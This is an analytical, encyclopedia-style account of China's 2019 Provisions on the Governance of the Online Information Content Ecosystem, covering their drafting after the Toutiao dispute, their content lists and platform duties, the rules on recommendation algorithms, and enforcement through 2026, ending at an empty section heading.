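# China's 2019 Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem

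## How the rule came to be written, 2016 to December 2019

The Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem are a binding Chinese rule on what people may post online and what internet companies must do about it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content, issued them, and they took effect on 1 March 2020. Their 42 articles sort content into encouraged, illegal and negative information, and set duties for content producers, platforms, users and industry associations.

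Most of the rule is internet regulation of a kind China had practised for two decades. It belongs in the history of AI regulation mainly because one article covers feeds that an algorithm personalises for each user. In *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) counts the 2019 Provisions and a rule on online audio and video from the month before as the CAC's first attempt to formally regulate recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In 2021 and 2022, China became the first country to introduce detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI, and Sheehan finds a "relatively crude preview" of many of their requirements in the two 2019 texts.

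### The regulator and its instrument

The CAC dates from 2014. Its main job has always been online content, though it has since taken on cybersecurity, data and many other internet matters. It is both a party body and a government body, "one organization with two nameplates" in the Chinese phrase that Sheehan quotes. As a government body, it gets its authority over content from a notice issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. The CAC cited that notice in its rules for online news, which are available in English as DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017).

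China Justice Observer's *Regulations on Ecological Governance of Network Information* (2019) classes the 2019 Provisions as a departmental rule. A ministry-level body can issue such a rule by itself, without a vote of the legislature, and the rule binds companies and individuals across the country. It ranks below laws passed by the legislature and regulations issued by the State Council. Under China's Legislation Law, a departmental rule must implement a higher law or State Council measure, and without that basis it cannot reduce citizens' rights or add to their duties. It also cannot create a crime. Where no higher law set a penalty, the Administrative Penalty Law then in force allowed a ministry to impose only warnings and limited fines. To impose heavier penalties, a regulator had to cite a statute, as the CAC does repeatedly in the 2019 Provisions.

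Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019) defines "ecosystem governance" as activity by government, companies, society and internet users both to promote "positive energy" and to deal with illegal and negative information. "Positive energy" is party language for content that serves the party's social and policy goals.

The China Media Project, a research group, connected the rule's list of actors with Xi Jinping's revival of the "mass line", the Mao-era practice of enlisting ordinary people in the party's work. During the drafting, the news app of China Youth Daily, the Communist Youth League's newspaper, described the list more favorably, as a "collaborative governance model" that would overcome the opposition between market and government.

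### The dispute over Toutiao

The article on algorithms grew out of a dispute with ByteDance. The company, which later made TikTok, launched the news app Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") in 2012. Toutiao gathers stories and other content and uses an algorithm to tailor each user's stream to their interests. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China.

In 2016 Xi told the official media that their surname must be "the party". In December of that year ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine Caijing that Toutiao was not a media company. Zhang said that media have to "educate people and convey propositions", in the translation by TechNode (2017), and that Toutiao did neither. What mattered most, in Zhang's view, was distributing information efficiently and satisfying people's demand for it. Zhang also said the company did not need an editor-in-chief.

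People's Daily, the party's flagship newspaper, responded on 23 December 2016 with an editorial that did not name Toutiao. It argued that an era of algorithms had even greater need of editors-in-chief to "guard, guide, and lead". On 6 July 2017 the paper ran a commentary whose title the China Media Project translates as "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms". Its website then published three attacks, one a day, from 18 to 20 September 2017. The first blamed vulgar content on the replacement of human editors. The second was about the "information cocoon", in which readers meet only views like their own. The third covered copyright and the harm to creators, and called on the government to improve its rules. According to The China Story's *Arguing with Robots*, one People's Daily writer, Yu Sheng, hoped that human and machine would eventually meld, and recommended a good editor in the meantime.

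In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers over vulgar content and over running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao replaced its "Society" channel with a default feed called "New Era", one of Xi's slogans, which carried news that followed the party line. At a company event the next month, its senior algorithm architect publicly explained how the recommendations worked. Even so, state television accused Toutiao in late March 2018 of showing users illegal medical advertisements, and in April the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator permanently closed another ByteDance product, the joke-sharing app Neihan Duanzi.

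Zhang apologised in a letter posted at about four in the morning on 11 April 2018. Bandurski (2018), in *Tech shame in the new era*, likened it to a *jiantao*, the self-criticism that people in trouble with the party make before its leaders. The state broadcaster CGTN reported in *Toutiao CEO apologizes for vulgar content found on its jokes app* that Zhang admitted the company's products had violated core socialist values. Sixteen months earlier Zhang had seen no need for even one editor-in-chief, but he now promised to enlarge the team of censors from 6,000 to 10,000, as Fan (2018) reported in *Why China Cracked Down on the Social-Media Giant Bytedance*.

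Some of the complaints were about real abuses. Medical advertisements were a serious matter because a college student had died in 2016 after treatment found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. An employee of a different news app told Sheehan that whenever monthly user numbers dipped, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds and the numbers recovered. Sheehan nonetheless thinks the deeper issue was who chooses the news. Since 1949 the party had largely decided which stories the public saw first. Private media and websites had made that control harder to maintain, but officials could still find the person who had put a given story at the top. Toutiao showed every reader a different front page, and no person had chosen the top story.

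Sheehan infers this from published articles and the sequence of events, and the party's internal reasoning may have been messier. But concern about vulgarity alone doesn't explain the facts well. A better filter would have dealt with vulgarity, whereas People's Daily kept asking for an editor, and Toutiao's first big concession was a political news channel. Weibo, China's large microblogging service, made a similar concession in 2018. It suspended its top-search list for a week after official criticism and restored it with its own "New Era" section, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’*.

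Regulators had punished companies one at a time but had not set a general rule for recommendation systems. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. Recommendation algorithms were among the committee's first subjects, and companies, academics and think tanks took part in its workshops. The committee drafted a pledge for companies to "spread a positive and healthy online culture" and respect users' right to choose. Both ideas also appear in the 2019 Provisions, but there is no evidence that the drafters took them from the committee.

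### The September 2019 draft and the final text

The CAC published a draft on 10 September 2019 and took comments until 10 October. The China Media Project compared it with the final version and found little substantive change. That is fair overall, but several of the smaller changes are worth knowing about.

The title became narrower. The draft was about governing the "internet ecosystem", and the final title has "online information content ecosystem". The trade group behind USITO's *CAC Finalized Regulation on Governance of Internet Information Content Ecosystem* took this as a reduction in scope. It looks more like a correction of the label. The draft's definition, which Hu and Xu (2019), in *网信办发布《网络生态治理规定》，网络信息内容治理迎来大机遇*, set out in a stockbroker's note, already had online content as the main object of governance. (The note also recommended shares in five companies, in lines of business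 such as monitoring online opinion and managing network traffic.)

The definition became more political. In the draft, the purpose was a "civilised and healthy" online ecosystem. The final Article 2 makes socialist core values the foundation and adds two goals, a comprehensive system of internet governance and a "clear and bright" cyberspace. Both phrases appear in a decision that the party's Central Committee adopted at its Fourth Plenum in October 2019, after the draft but before the final text. Wu Jinchao, in a commentary in *ネットワーク情報コンテンツ環境ガバナンス規定* (Yamamoto 2021), a Japanese translation and study of the rule, quotes the passage and reads the 2019 Provisions as expressing that plenum's line. The drafters very probably updated the definition to match the decision.

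The South China Morning Post translated the draft's rule on algorithms as requiring platforms that push customised information to "build recommendation systems that promote mainstream values", with mechanisms for "manual intervention and override". The final Article 12 doesn't mention mainstream values. It requires a recommendation model that complies with Articles 10 and 11, plus mechanisms for human intervention and for users' own choice. Article 11 does mention mainstream values, but its verb is "encourage". On paper, the CAC replaced a broad ideological standard with a cross-reference to specific lists and places on the screen. User choice may not have been new in the final text, since the newspaper's "override" may be a loose translation of the same words. The draft also told platforms to manage recommendations through "manual editing or machine algorithms" (Udemans, 2019), and the final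 text has nothing similar.

The treatment of negative information may have softened as well. According to a law firm's summary, CMS Law-Now's *China issues opinions to regulate educational application programs* (2019), the draft prohibited producers from making anything on either the illegal or the "improper" list. The final text requires them only to "prevent and resist" the second kind. This change is uncertain because the summary may have simplified the draft's wording. There is clearer evidence that one item was dropped. The South China Morning Post reported that the draft's harmful content included flaunting wealth and extravagant lifestyles, and the final list of negative information has no such entry.

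The draft set fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $14,000 to $70,000 at the time) for serious content violations. The final text dropped these figures and gave no others, "leaving the question of fines ambiguous", as the China Media Project put it. The penalty articles partly clarify the question. When a platform spreads illegal information, Article 35 refers regulators to the Cybersecurity Law and the State Council's rules. When a platform breaks the algorithm article, Article 37 has the CAC's offices summon the company for a talk, warn it and order a correction by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can make it suspend updates and apply whatever other laws provide.

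The limits on departmental rules are a plausible reason for the deletion. It may also have made little difference to the CAC, because the Cybersecurity Law then in force already set fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for operators that refused to take down prohibited content. The final text sets no fines of its own for breaching duties that that law does not mention, such as the duty to design recommendation models properly.

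### Publication and first reactions

Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director, signed the 2019 Provisions on 15 December 2019 as the agency's Order No. 5, and the CAC published them on 20 December. Article 1 names three legal bases: the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Internet Information Service Management Measures. The third is by far the oldest. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000) lists it as State Council Decree No. 292, issued on 25 September 2000. Much of the Provisions' list of illegal information comes from these older texts. Wu compares the list with the Cybersecurity Law and the 2000 Measures and identifies one new item, the ban on defaming heroes and martyrs, which Wu traces to a 2018 statute.

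The CAC presented the rule as a clarification. An unnamed official said in a December interview that it specified the scope of positive, illegal and harmful information and encouraged producers to make more positive information. This description has some merit. The China Media Project pointed out that earlier propaganda policy had told the news media to emphasise the positive but had generally not said what counted as positive. The new rule listed seven kinds of positive information and addressed the list to anyone who posts.

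Foreign reporters mostly saw the rules as tighter censorship. Japan's Kyodo news agency said stronger control of online speech was inevitable and warned that a wide range of content could become punishable, depending on how the party and government interpreted the text. Engadget (2019) took "positive" ideas to mean government policies and quoted the ban on content that subverts state power or undermines national unity. That ban repeats the Measures of 2000 almost word for word. The Wall Street Journal also expected tighter control, and its headline, preserved in the Benton Institute's *China’s New Internet-Censorship Rules Highlight Role of Algorithms* (2019), emphasized the recommendation systems.

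Sheehan, who could compare the Provisions with later rules, places less emphasis on their treatment of algorithms. The text mostly listed undesirable content, and algorithms were not its central focus. The CAC also did not explain what users' right to choose meant in practice.

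## What the text requires of platforms, producers and users

Almost everyone online in China has duties under the 2019 Provisions. Article 41 defines a producer as any organisation or individual that makes, copies or publishes content, a platform as any service that spreads it, and a user as any organisation or individual that uses such a service. Someone who posts a video is a producer, and becomes a user when replying to the comments underneath. Harris Sliwoski's *China's Glorious New Internet Censorship* says the rule applies to "literally everyone that uses the Internet". Wu considers the equal treatment of individuals and organisations the Provisions' distinguishing feature.

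AppInChina, a company that publishes foreign apps in China, offers a full English translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2019 text, titled *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*. It mostly follows the Chinese closely, though it translates negative information as "adverse information" and key positions as "key links".

### Encouraged, illegal and negative information

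Article 5 encourages producers to make seven kinds of content, listing Xi Jinping Thought first and the party's policies second. The others include economic and social achievements, socialist core values, and answers to public concerns that help in "guiding the masses to reach consensus". The list also includes content that raises the international influence of Chinese culture. Wu thinks this item is closer to a slogan than a legal provision, because individuals in China can use only domestic social networks such as Weibo and so have little chance of influencing foreigners.

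Article 6 bans eleven kinds of content outright. Most of them are old. Article 15 of the State Council's 2000 Measures, in DigiChina's translation, has nine items, and seven of those reappear in the 2019 Provisions with the same wording in Chinese:

- opposing the basic principles of the constitution
- endangering national security, leaking state secrets, subverting state power or damaging national unity
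- harming the honour or interests of the state
- inciting ethnic hatred or discrimination
- undermining religious policy, or promoting cults and "feudal superstitions"
- spreading obscenity, gambling, violence or incitement to crime
- anything else that laws or administrative regulations prohibit

The Provisions reword the other two items. The item on rumours now covers disruption of the economic order as well as the social order, and the item on insult and slander now mentions reputation and privacy.

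Two items have no counterpart in the 2000 list. One bans promoting terrorism and extremism, which the Cybersecurity Law had already prohibited. That law also mentions economic order, reputation and privacy, so the rewording probably came from it too. The other item bans defaming heroes and martyrs, in almost the same words as the 2018 statute it is based on. Wang writes in *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* that some observers saw this ban as an attempt to control how people tell China's history. Article 6 made very little speech newly illegal, as one would expect of a departmental rule.

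The 2000 Measures may also change soon. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a second public consultation on a rewritten version, with comments due by 2 August. Article 3 of the draft calls for socialist core values, a "clear and bright" cyberspace and a healthy online ecosystem. Articles 2 and 8 of the 2019 Provisions contain nearly all of this language, which the 2000 text lacks.

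Article 7 has no equivalent in the 2000 Measures. It lists nine kinds of negative information, which producers must take steps to "prevent and resist":

- exaggerated headlines that seriously misrepresent the content
- hype about gossip and scandals
- improper comments on disasters and major accidents
- sexual innuendo
- gore and cruelty that cause physical or mental discomfort
- incitement to discriminate against groups or people from particular regions
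- vulgar and kitsch content
- content that may lead minors into unsafe acts, breaches of social morality or bad habits
- any other content with a bad effect on the online ecosystem

Much of this is ordinary media standards. But Wu notes that the restrictions on producers also cover nearly every kind of speech that had tended to bring criticism on the government, such as remarks about natural disasters and serious accidents.

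### The duties of platforms

Article 8 gives platforms the "primary responsibility" for managing the content they carry. Wang quotes a 2016 speech in which Xi applied the phrase to internet companies, and finds the same phrase in all relevant regulations since 2017. Companies police content first, and the state supervises the companies. Platform executives told Wang that they mainly moderate user-generated content. Platforms generally do not moderate posts from media organisations and government accounts, although keyword filters and user complaints still apply to those posts.

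Under Article 9, each platform must write detailed governance rules, put a named person in charge of them, and employ enough trained staff for the size of its service. It must also have systems for registering users, managing accounts, reviewing posts and comments, patrolling content in real time, responding to emergencies and dealing with rumours. Wang contrasts the real-time patrolling with European Union law, which bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

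Article 10 forbids platforms from spreading illegal information and requires them to prevent and resist the spread of negative information. When they find either kind, they must deal with it immediately, keep records and report it to the authorities. This is considerably stricter than Article 16 of the 2000 Measures, which required a provider to act only when content "clearly" belonged to the banned list. The 2019 text drops that word and extends the duty to negative information. Read literally, it obliges a platform to report every misleading headline it finds, which no large service could usefully do.

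The remaining duties are more administrative:

- **Advertising (Article 14):** platforms must check the advertisements they display and deal with illegal ones.
- **Rules and account credit (Article 15):** they must publish their rules, explain users' rights and obligations, and adjust the services each account receives to its credit record. Wang describes how this works: a platform downgrades accounts that post illegal or harmful content, and can close the worst offenders' accounts and stop them registering again.
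- **Complaints (Article 16):** they must provide a prominent, convenient way to complain, act promptly and tell people the result.
- **Annual reports (Article 17):** they must report each year on their governance work, the performance of the person in charge and public opinion of the results. The article names no recipient. Wu infers from Article 33, under which regulators periodically assess platforms, that the reports go to the cyberspace authorities.

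The Chinese text of Article 13 only encourages platforms to develop a mode suitable for minors, though Hunton's *Provisions on the Governance of Network Information Content Ecology Goes into Effect* lists products for minors among the requirements.

### Articles 11 and 12: encouragement or duty?

Article 11 identifies thirteen key positions. They include the first screen and pop-ups of news services, trending topics on microblogs, suggested search terms, and the "discover" pages and charts of video services. They also include the skins and word suggestions of keyboard apps, the home pages of shopping sites, and preinstalled phone software. The last two are whole sections and products made for minors, and any other prominent place likely to attract attention.

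The first paragraph of Article 11 encourages platforms to keep to a "mainstream value orientation", improve their recommendation mechanisms and actively show encouraged information in key positions. The second forbids them to show negative information there. Article 12 requires every platform that pushes content with a personalised algorithm to set up a recommendation model that "meets the requirements of Articles 10 and 11", and to have mechanisms for human intervention and user choice.

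A company's lawyer would argue that the encouragement in Article 11 is not a duty, and that the article's only requirement is the ban in its second paragraph. On that reading, a recommendation model must exclude illegal information, work against negative information and keep it out of the key positions, but need not promote the party's policies. Article 36 supports this reading, since it punishes only breaches of Article 11's second paragraph.

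Article 36 also supports the opposite reading. It cites only half of Article 11, whereas Article 12 cites the whole article, which suggests that the drafters meant Article 12 to include the first paragraph. That paragraph is also the one that mentions recommendation mechanisms. If Article 12 does include it, the CAC could summon a company whose feed neglected encouraged information, because Article 37 penalises breaches of Article 12. Article 11 alone would not give the CAC that power.

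Commentators have described the promotion of approved content both as a requirement for platforms and as something they are encouraged to do. Hunton says platforms are merely "encouraged" to amplify such content. Wang says in one passage that the rule requires platforms to actively distribute positive content, and in another that it encourages them to.

The narrower reading fits the wording better. Elsewhere in the text, the things platforms are "encouraged" to do carry no penalty, and the drafters had removed an explicit duty to build systems that promote mainstream values. However, a cautious platform would probably treat the encouragement as an instruction, because the CAC both interprets and enforces the rule, and a company has little to gain from contesting a warning over this point. Companies had also been promoting such material before there was any written rule to do so. The South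 China Morning Post reported that when Weibo restored its trending lists in 2018, it used a new political section to recommend topics ranging from the party's anti-corruption inspections to China's contribution to world growth.

The reference to Article 11 also raises a problem with personalised feeds. The first screen of a video service is a key position, and many video apps open directly onto a personalised feed, so the ban on negative information seems to apply to whatever the algorithm puts there for each user. It is unclear whether the ban still applies after the user scrolls down, though the thirteenth item is broad enough for a regulator to say that it does.

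Article 12 doesn't define human intervention or user choice. Human intervention could mean that staff approve items in advance, or only that they override the algorithm when something goes wrong. User choice could mean being able to switch personalisation off, or only to select topics. Even broad user choice would not change a trending list that everybody sees. The CAC later wrote separate rules for recommendation algorithms, in force from 1 March 2022 and available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

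### Users, shared bans and industry bodies

Article 18 requires users to behave in a civilised way and express themselves rationally in posts, replies, messages and "bullet screen" comments, which scroll across a video as it plays. They may not post illegal information and must prevent and resist negative information. Under Article 19, anyone who creates or manages a chat group or forum section, such as a parent who runs a school's chat group, must regulate what people post in it. Article 20 encourages users to report illegal and negative content.

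Articles 21 to 25 bind producers, platforms and users. Article 21 prohibits insults, slander, threats, rumours and invasions of privacy. Article 22 forbids harming others or seeking illegal gain by publishing or deleting information, or by otherwise interfering with how it appears. This would apply to a business that deletes criticism for a fee. Article 24 bans fake traffic, false registrations, and the illegal trading or manipulation of accounts. Article 25 bars the illegal use of party and national symbols, or of officials' names, in online marketing.

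Article 23 forbids all three groups to use deep learning, virtual reality or other new technologies for activities that laws or administrative regulations prohibit. This adds very little, because it does not change whether a forged video, for example, is legal. The article does not require labels on synthetic content, although a separate November 2019 rule on online audio and video already required them for fake recordings made with such technologies.

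Articles 26 to 29 encourage industry associations to promote "positive energy", draw up self-regulatory pledges and content review standards, train their members' staff, and set up credit ratings with rewards and punishments. The Provisions set no penalty for associations that do none of this.

### Who gets punished, and how

The CAC had dropped the draft's fines, so the sanctions in Articles 34 to 38 depend heavily on other laws.

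| Duty | Sanction |
|---|---|
| Producers: no illegal information (Article 6) | The platform warns the producer, restricts functions, suspends updates or closes the account; it also removes the content, keeps records and reports (Article 34) |
| Platforms: handle illegal and negative information (Article 10); cooperate with inspections (Article 31) | Regulators apply the Cybersecurity Law, the 2000 Measures and other laws (Article 35) |
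| Platforms: no negative information in key positions (Article 11, second paragraph) | A talk, a warning and a deadline for correction; after refusal or in serious cases, suspension of updates and penalties under other laws (Article 36) |
| Platforms: internal systems (9), recommendation models (12), published rules and account credit (15), complaints (16), annual reports (17) | The same steps as under Article 36 (Article 37) |
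| Platforms: advertising checks (14). Users and group managers: Articles 18 and 19. Everyone: Articles 21 to 25 | Regulators apply other laws (Article 38) |
| Producers: prevent and resist negative information (Article 7) | No specific sanction |

Cyberspace offices at the large-city level or above can take the steps in Articles 36 and 37. AppInChina's translation omits "or above", which makes the power look purely local. For serious violations by anyone, Article 39 allows restrictions on providing online services, restrictions on online behaviour, and bans from the industry. Article 40 adds civil liability for harm and criminal liability where the conduct is a crime under another law. Platforms face milder civil liability than their duties to the state might suggest, because, as Wang points out, the Civil Code does not require a platform to pay damages if it acts in time after an injured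 user's notice.

Article 35 appears to punish platforms that fail to resist negative information anywhere on their services, but the laws it relies on mainly penalise failures to deal with prohibited content, and negative information is not in itself prohibited. Regulators can suspend a platform's updates if "exaggerated" or "improper" content appears in a key position, but they would need another law to shut the platform down. The content-related shutdown clauses in the 2000 Measures apply only to the nine kinds of content that those Measures ban. Moynihan and Patel (2021) nevertheless wrote that the CAC can suspend or shut down platforms that breach the ban on "exaggerated" or "improper" content.

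### A clickbait video, from upload to sanction

The first item of Article 7 covers content that has an exaggerated title and seriously fails to match it. An example would be a cooking video titled "Doctors beg families: throw out your rice cooker tonight" that only gives advice on cleaning the cooker's rubber seal.

The channel's owner is a producer and should have avoided such a title, but Article 34 doesn't apply because it covers only illegal information. The platform can still act under its own published rules, for instance by lowering the account's credit rating.

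Suppose a platform's reviewers miss a video with a misleading title, and the recommendation algorithm shows it to a million people because they keep clicking on it. One mistake would hardly prove that the algorithm violates Article 12. But if the company designed the algorithm to reward clicks and gave it no way to detect misleading titles, a regulator could fault the design. The CAC's local office would then summon the company under Article 37, warn it and set a deadline for changes.

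Next the video reaches the app's trending chart, which is a key position. The ban is absolute there, and Article 36 does not require proof that the company knew. The regulator again talks to the company, warns it and sets a deadline. If the company refuses to comply, or the case is serious, the regulator must order it to suspend updates.

VICE's *China Just Outlawed Clickbait and Sensationalist Headlines* is therefore right about the chart but wrong about the upload. If viewers panicked and officials decided that the title was a rumour that disturbed economic order, the video would be illegal information under Article 6. The platform would have to act against the channel under Article 34, and could itself face fines under the Cybersecurity Law, which China has since amended. The manufacturer might also sue. The Provisions do not explain how to tell an exaggeration from a rumour.

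### How vague are the lists?

When the rule took effect in March 2020, Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation project China Law Translate, called its new conditions "distressingly vague and easily abused". Business Insider quoted him in *China introduced a sweeping new law*, whose full headline repeats the mistake about an outright ban. At the time, officials were suppressing news about the coronavirus, and a hashtag about the rule drew more than three million views in one day. One commenter predicted a future of "only good news, and no bad news".

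In December 2019, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) said the rule clarified the "concrete scope" of each kind of information (translated by the China Media Project, 2020).

Some items in Article 7 are clearer than others. The clickbait item has a usable two-part test, and most people would recognise content that incites regional discrimination. The item on disasters is much vaguer. It bans "improper" comment from the key positions without defining the word, and it came into force during an epidemic. The last item is the weakest. Its counterpart in Article 6 covers only content that another law or regulation prohibits, but this one covers anything with a bad effect on the online ecosystem. Wu calls it vague because people will judge such effects differently.

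The illegal list also has vague phrases, such as harming the "honor or interests of the State", but these were already nineteen years old when the Provisions were issued. Daum's criticism of the new conditions therefore applies most strongly to negative information. An ordinary producer of negative information faces no specific sanction, but a platform does, and it can't know in advance how an official will read the negative list. It loses very little by removing a doubtful post, so the vague wording probably leads platforms to remove more than the text requires.

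Regulators have since clarified the eighth item of Article 7. Measures from the CAC and seven other departments, in effect since 1 March 2026, define four types of information that may harm minors' physical or mental health and give specific forms of each, NetEase reported. They cover material that may lead minors to imitate unsafe acts, breach social morality, develop extreme emotions or pick up bad habits, which is close to the original item.

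The wider complaint has also come from inside China. In an article published on 1 December 2026 in the party journal Qiushi, Xi wrote that there must be clear, recognisable standards for good and bad content. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, agreed in an editorial that day and asked for definitions of "positive voices" and "mainstream values" with clear boundaries, written as far as possible in nouns and verbs. The editorial doesn't mention the 2019 Provisions, but the CAC's official had claimed seven years earlier that they provided this kind of clarity.

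Yicai's editorial also calls for regulators and internet users to settle the definitions together. It proposes defining bad content partly by whether it is likely to harm the wider public, and says the law should protect any taste, highbrow or popular, that does not offend public order and good morals. Under that test, Article 7's item on vulgar and kitsch content would be hard to justify in its present form.

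## How it has been enforced, March 2020 to December 2026

When the 2019 Provisions took effect in March 2020, officials were already punishing people for "rumours" about COVID-19. Two months later, *China's Provinces at Forefront of Online Censorship Enforcement* (Azeem 2020) linked the Provisions to a censorship drive of "unprecedented scope". But all the dated punishments in that article came before March. In January, internet police investigated 385 people in Guangxi, 72 in Qinghai and 66 in Ningxia. On 28 February, Jiangxi's internet office said police had detained a man for five days for claiming that ten people in the province had died of the disease.

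These cases must have been based on other laws, since the Provisions were not yet in force. Even after they took effect, the Provisions could not have justified the detention, because a departmental rule cannot authorise detention. Police have that power under a statute, the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which covers spreading rumours. Azeem also mentions 60 people punished in Jiangsu but gives no date or legal basis.

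The rule's early effects were mostly organisational. Provincial internet offices launched sites to rebut rumours, modelled on a national site from 2018. The internet provider China Netcom publicly recognised the rule on 1 March and called on companies and users to fight rumours together. A popular Weibo hashtag about the rule disappeared on 2 March.

### From a complaint to a fine

When the Provisions took effect, cyberspace offices were following procedures that DigiChina published in English as DigiChina's *Regulations for Internet Content Management Administration Law Enforcement Procedures* (2017). A draft of the rules that replaced them, DigiChina's *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments* (2022), shows in more detail how a case runs:

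1. An office receives a lead from an inspection, a complaint or another authority.
2. If it suspects a punishable violation, it opens a case, normally within seven working days, and assigns at least two officers.
3. The officers question people and collect evidence such as web pages and logs. Once the facts prove a violation, they order the company to correct it, even if the investigation is still running.
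4. They recommend a penalty, or none if the violation was minor, caused no harm and the company fixed it promptly.
5. Before certain penalties, the company can ask for a hearing.

The draft also spares a company that can prove it was not at fault. That softens the otherwise absolute ban on negative information in key positions.

Article 36 of the Provisions adds measures for breaches of that ban, from a talk to a suspension of updates, but any fine must be imposed under another law. Where several laws allow a fine for the same violation, the draft procedures permit only one, under the provision with the heaviest fine.

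In December 2021 the CAC fined Weibo 3 million yuan for repeatedly publishing illegal information, under laws on cybersecurity, the protection of minors and other matters, NDTV reported. Beijing's cyberspace office had already imposed 44 penalties on the company that year, totalling 14.3 million yuan. The average penalty was 325,000 yuan, within the Cybersecurity Law's range for fines at the time of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan. The 3 million yuan fine was well above that range, so it probably combined several violations or drew on a different law.

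The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, allows a fine for a first failure to deal with prohibited content and raises the maximum to 10 million yuan where the consequences are especially serious. Article 35 of the Provisions refers to the law without giving figures, so the higher fines apply without the CAC having to amend the Provisions. These fines still cover only illegal information, so a platform that had only allowed gossip on its trending list would not face them.

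### Five trending lists in September 2025

The clearest cases under the Provisions came in September 2025, when the CAC disciplined five platforms within two weeks over their trending lists. It acted against the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu on 11 September, Weibo and the short-video app Kuaishou on 20 September, and Toutiao and Alibaba's UC Browser on 23 September, according to Caixin's *China’s Online Content Crackdown Hits ByteDance and Alibaba Units* (2025).

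The 2019 Provisions are the named legal basis in at least three of these cases. Xiaohongshu had often placed celebrity updates and trivial terms high on its list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued preliminary findings following investigation into Xiaohongshu platform*. The complaint against Weibo was much the same. Under the CAC's guidance, Beijing's cyberspace office summoned Weibo, warned it, set a deadline for corrections and took action against the staff responsible. The notice, translated in Deep News' *Cyberspace Regulators Take Legal Action Against Weibo Platform for Disrupting Online Ecosystem* (2025), gives no article number.

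In the Kuaishou notice, however, the regulator objected to "negative information" in the "main trending list", in the wording of GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration Department lawfully investigates and handles the case* (2025). That objection was almost certainly based on the ban in the second paragraph of Article 11. The talk, warning and deadline also match the first stage of Article 36. Article 36 doesn't mention disciplining staff, so that part of the Weibo penalty was probably based on the "other relevant regulations" that the notice also cites.

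The conduct fits Article 7 less neatly. The article lists hype about gossip and scandals, but a trivial topic that is neither would fall only under its vague last item. The complaint against UC Browser was further removed from celebrity news. According to Caixin, the browser's list had clusters of topics about "extreme and sensitive negative incidents" from non-authoritative sources. Article 7 does not classify content as negative based on who published it.

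Luo and Li (2025) reported in *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* that Weibo and Kuaishou had both accepted their penalties. Weibo, which had just received a warning for breaking the ban in Article 11, promised to upgrade its algorithms and highlight topics of public value. The article encourages this kind of promotion but does not require it.

Weibo's trending list was suspended for a week in January 2018 after the CAC complained of "obscene and wrongly oriented content", according to Caixin's *Weibo Trending Function Suspended After Regulator Calls It ‘Obscene’* (2018). In June 2020 the CAC ordered another week's suspension and had its Beijing office impose a fine of an undisclosed amount. It accused Weibo of "disrupting online communication order" in a case involving a person surnamed Jiang, Sixth Tone (2020) reported. Article 36 allows this kind of suspension, but the CAC had obtained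 the same result in 2018 without any such article. The Provisions gave it a written basis for what it was already doing. They did not make the penalties harsher, as the warning in 2025 was lighter than either suspension.

### The Qinglang campaigns

The CAC does much of its enforcement through its Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaigns, each aimed at a few kinds of content or conduct. The nine priorities for 2023 included independent media accounts, paid posters, short videos and the online environment for minors. They also included "key traffic points" such as trending lists, which largely overlap with the key positions in Article 11. Liu (2023) reported in the Legal Daily that the campaign on independent media required platforms to inspect themselves and correct any problems they found.

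Liu also gives the official results for 2022. Besides removing content and dealing with accounts, the campaigns took down more than 2,890 apps and mini-programs, dissolved 260,000 groups and forums, and closed more than 7,300 websites. On 1 December 2026, Zhuang Rongwen, who still heads the Cyberspace Administration of China, published totals for 2021 to 2025, covering more than 60 campaigns.

A campaign against the misuse of AI began in April 2026. According to Legal Daily's *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* (2026), its first phase dealt with unregistered models, weak safety filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. That phase also led to action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. The second phase, described in Xinhua's *查处账号4.9万余个 中央网信办深入整治AI应用乱象* (2026), targeted AI-made falsehoods, impersonation, violent or vulgar content, and harm to minors.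 In September, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported on a campaign against malicious content about businesses.

| Campaigns | Items removed | Accounts dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2022 | 54.3 million | 6.8 million |
| All, 2021 to 2025 | 828 million | 170 million |
| AI misuse, first phase, April to early July 2026 | 6 million | 26,000 |
| AI misuse, second phase, reported 2 September 2026 | 5.61 million | 49,000 |
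| Content about businesses, reported 19 September 2026 | 1.56 million | 26,000 |

The totals are evidence of a very large removal effort, and the choice of campaigns shows what the CAC was worried about. But the totals are a poor measure of compliance, since full compliance would presumably produce a low count. If the two long-run totals are comparable, the other four years averaged about 193 million removals each, more than three times the 2022 figure. For accounts, the average was six times the 2022 figure. Perhaps violations multiplied, platforms got better at finding them, or officials changed what they counted. The published numbers are not enough to tell which.

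The five-year and 2022 totals also combine illegal and negative information, so they do not show how much of the removed content was prohibited. At least some totals combine removals by regulators and companies. The figure for the business campaign covers removals by both cyberspace offices and major commercial platforms. Removal counts also do not show how many removals were mistaken. The business campaign targeted accounts that collected negative information about companies or revived old news about them, and some of that material may well have been true.

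Zhuang's own assessment is more useful here. Some platforms still put traffic before responsibility, Zhuang wrote, and abuses with money behind them easily return.

### What platforms changed in their algorithms

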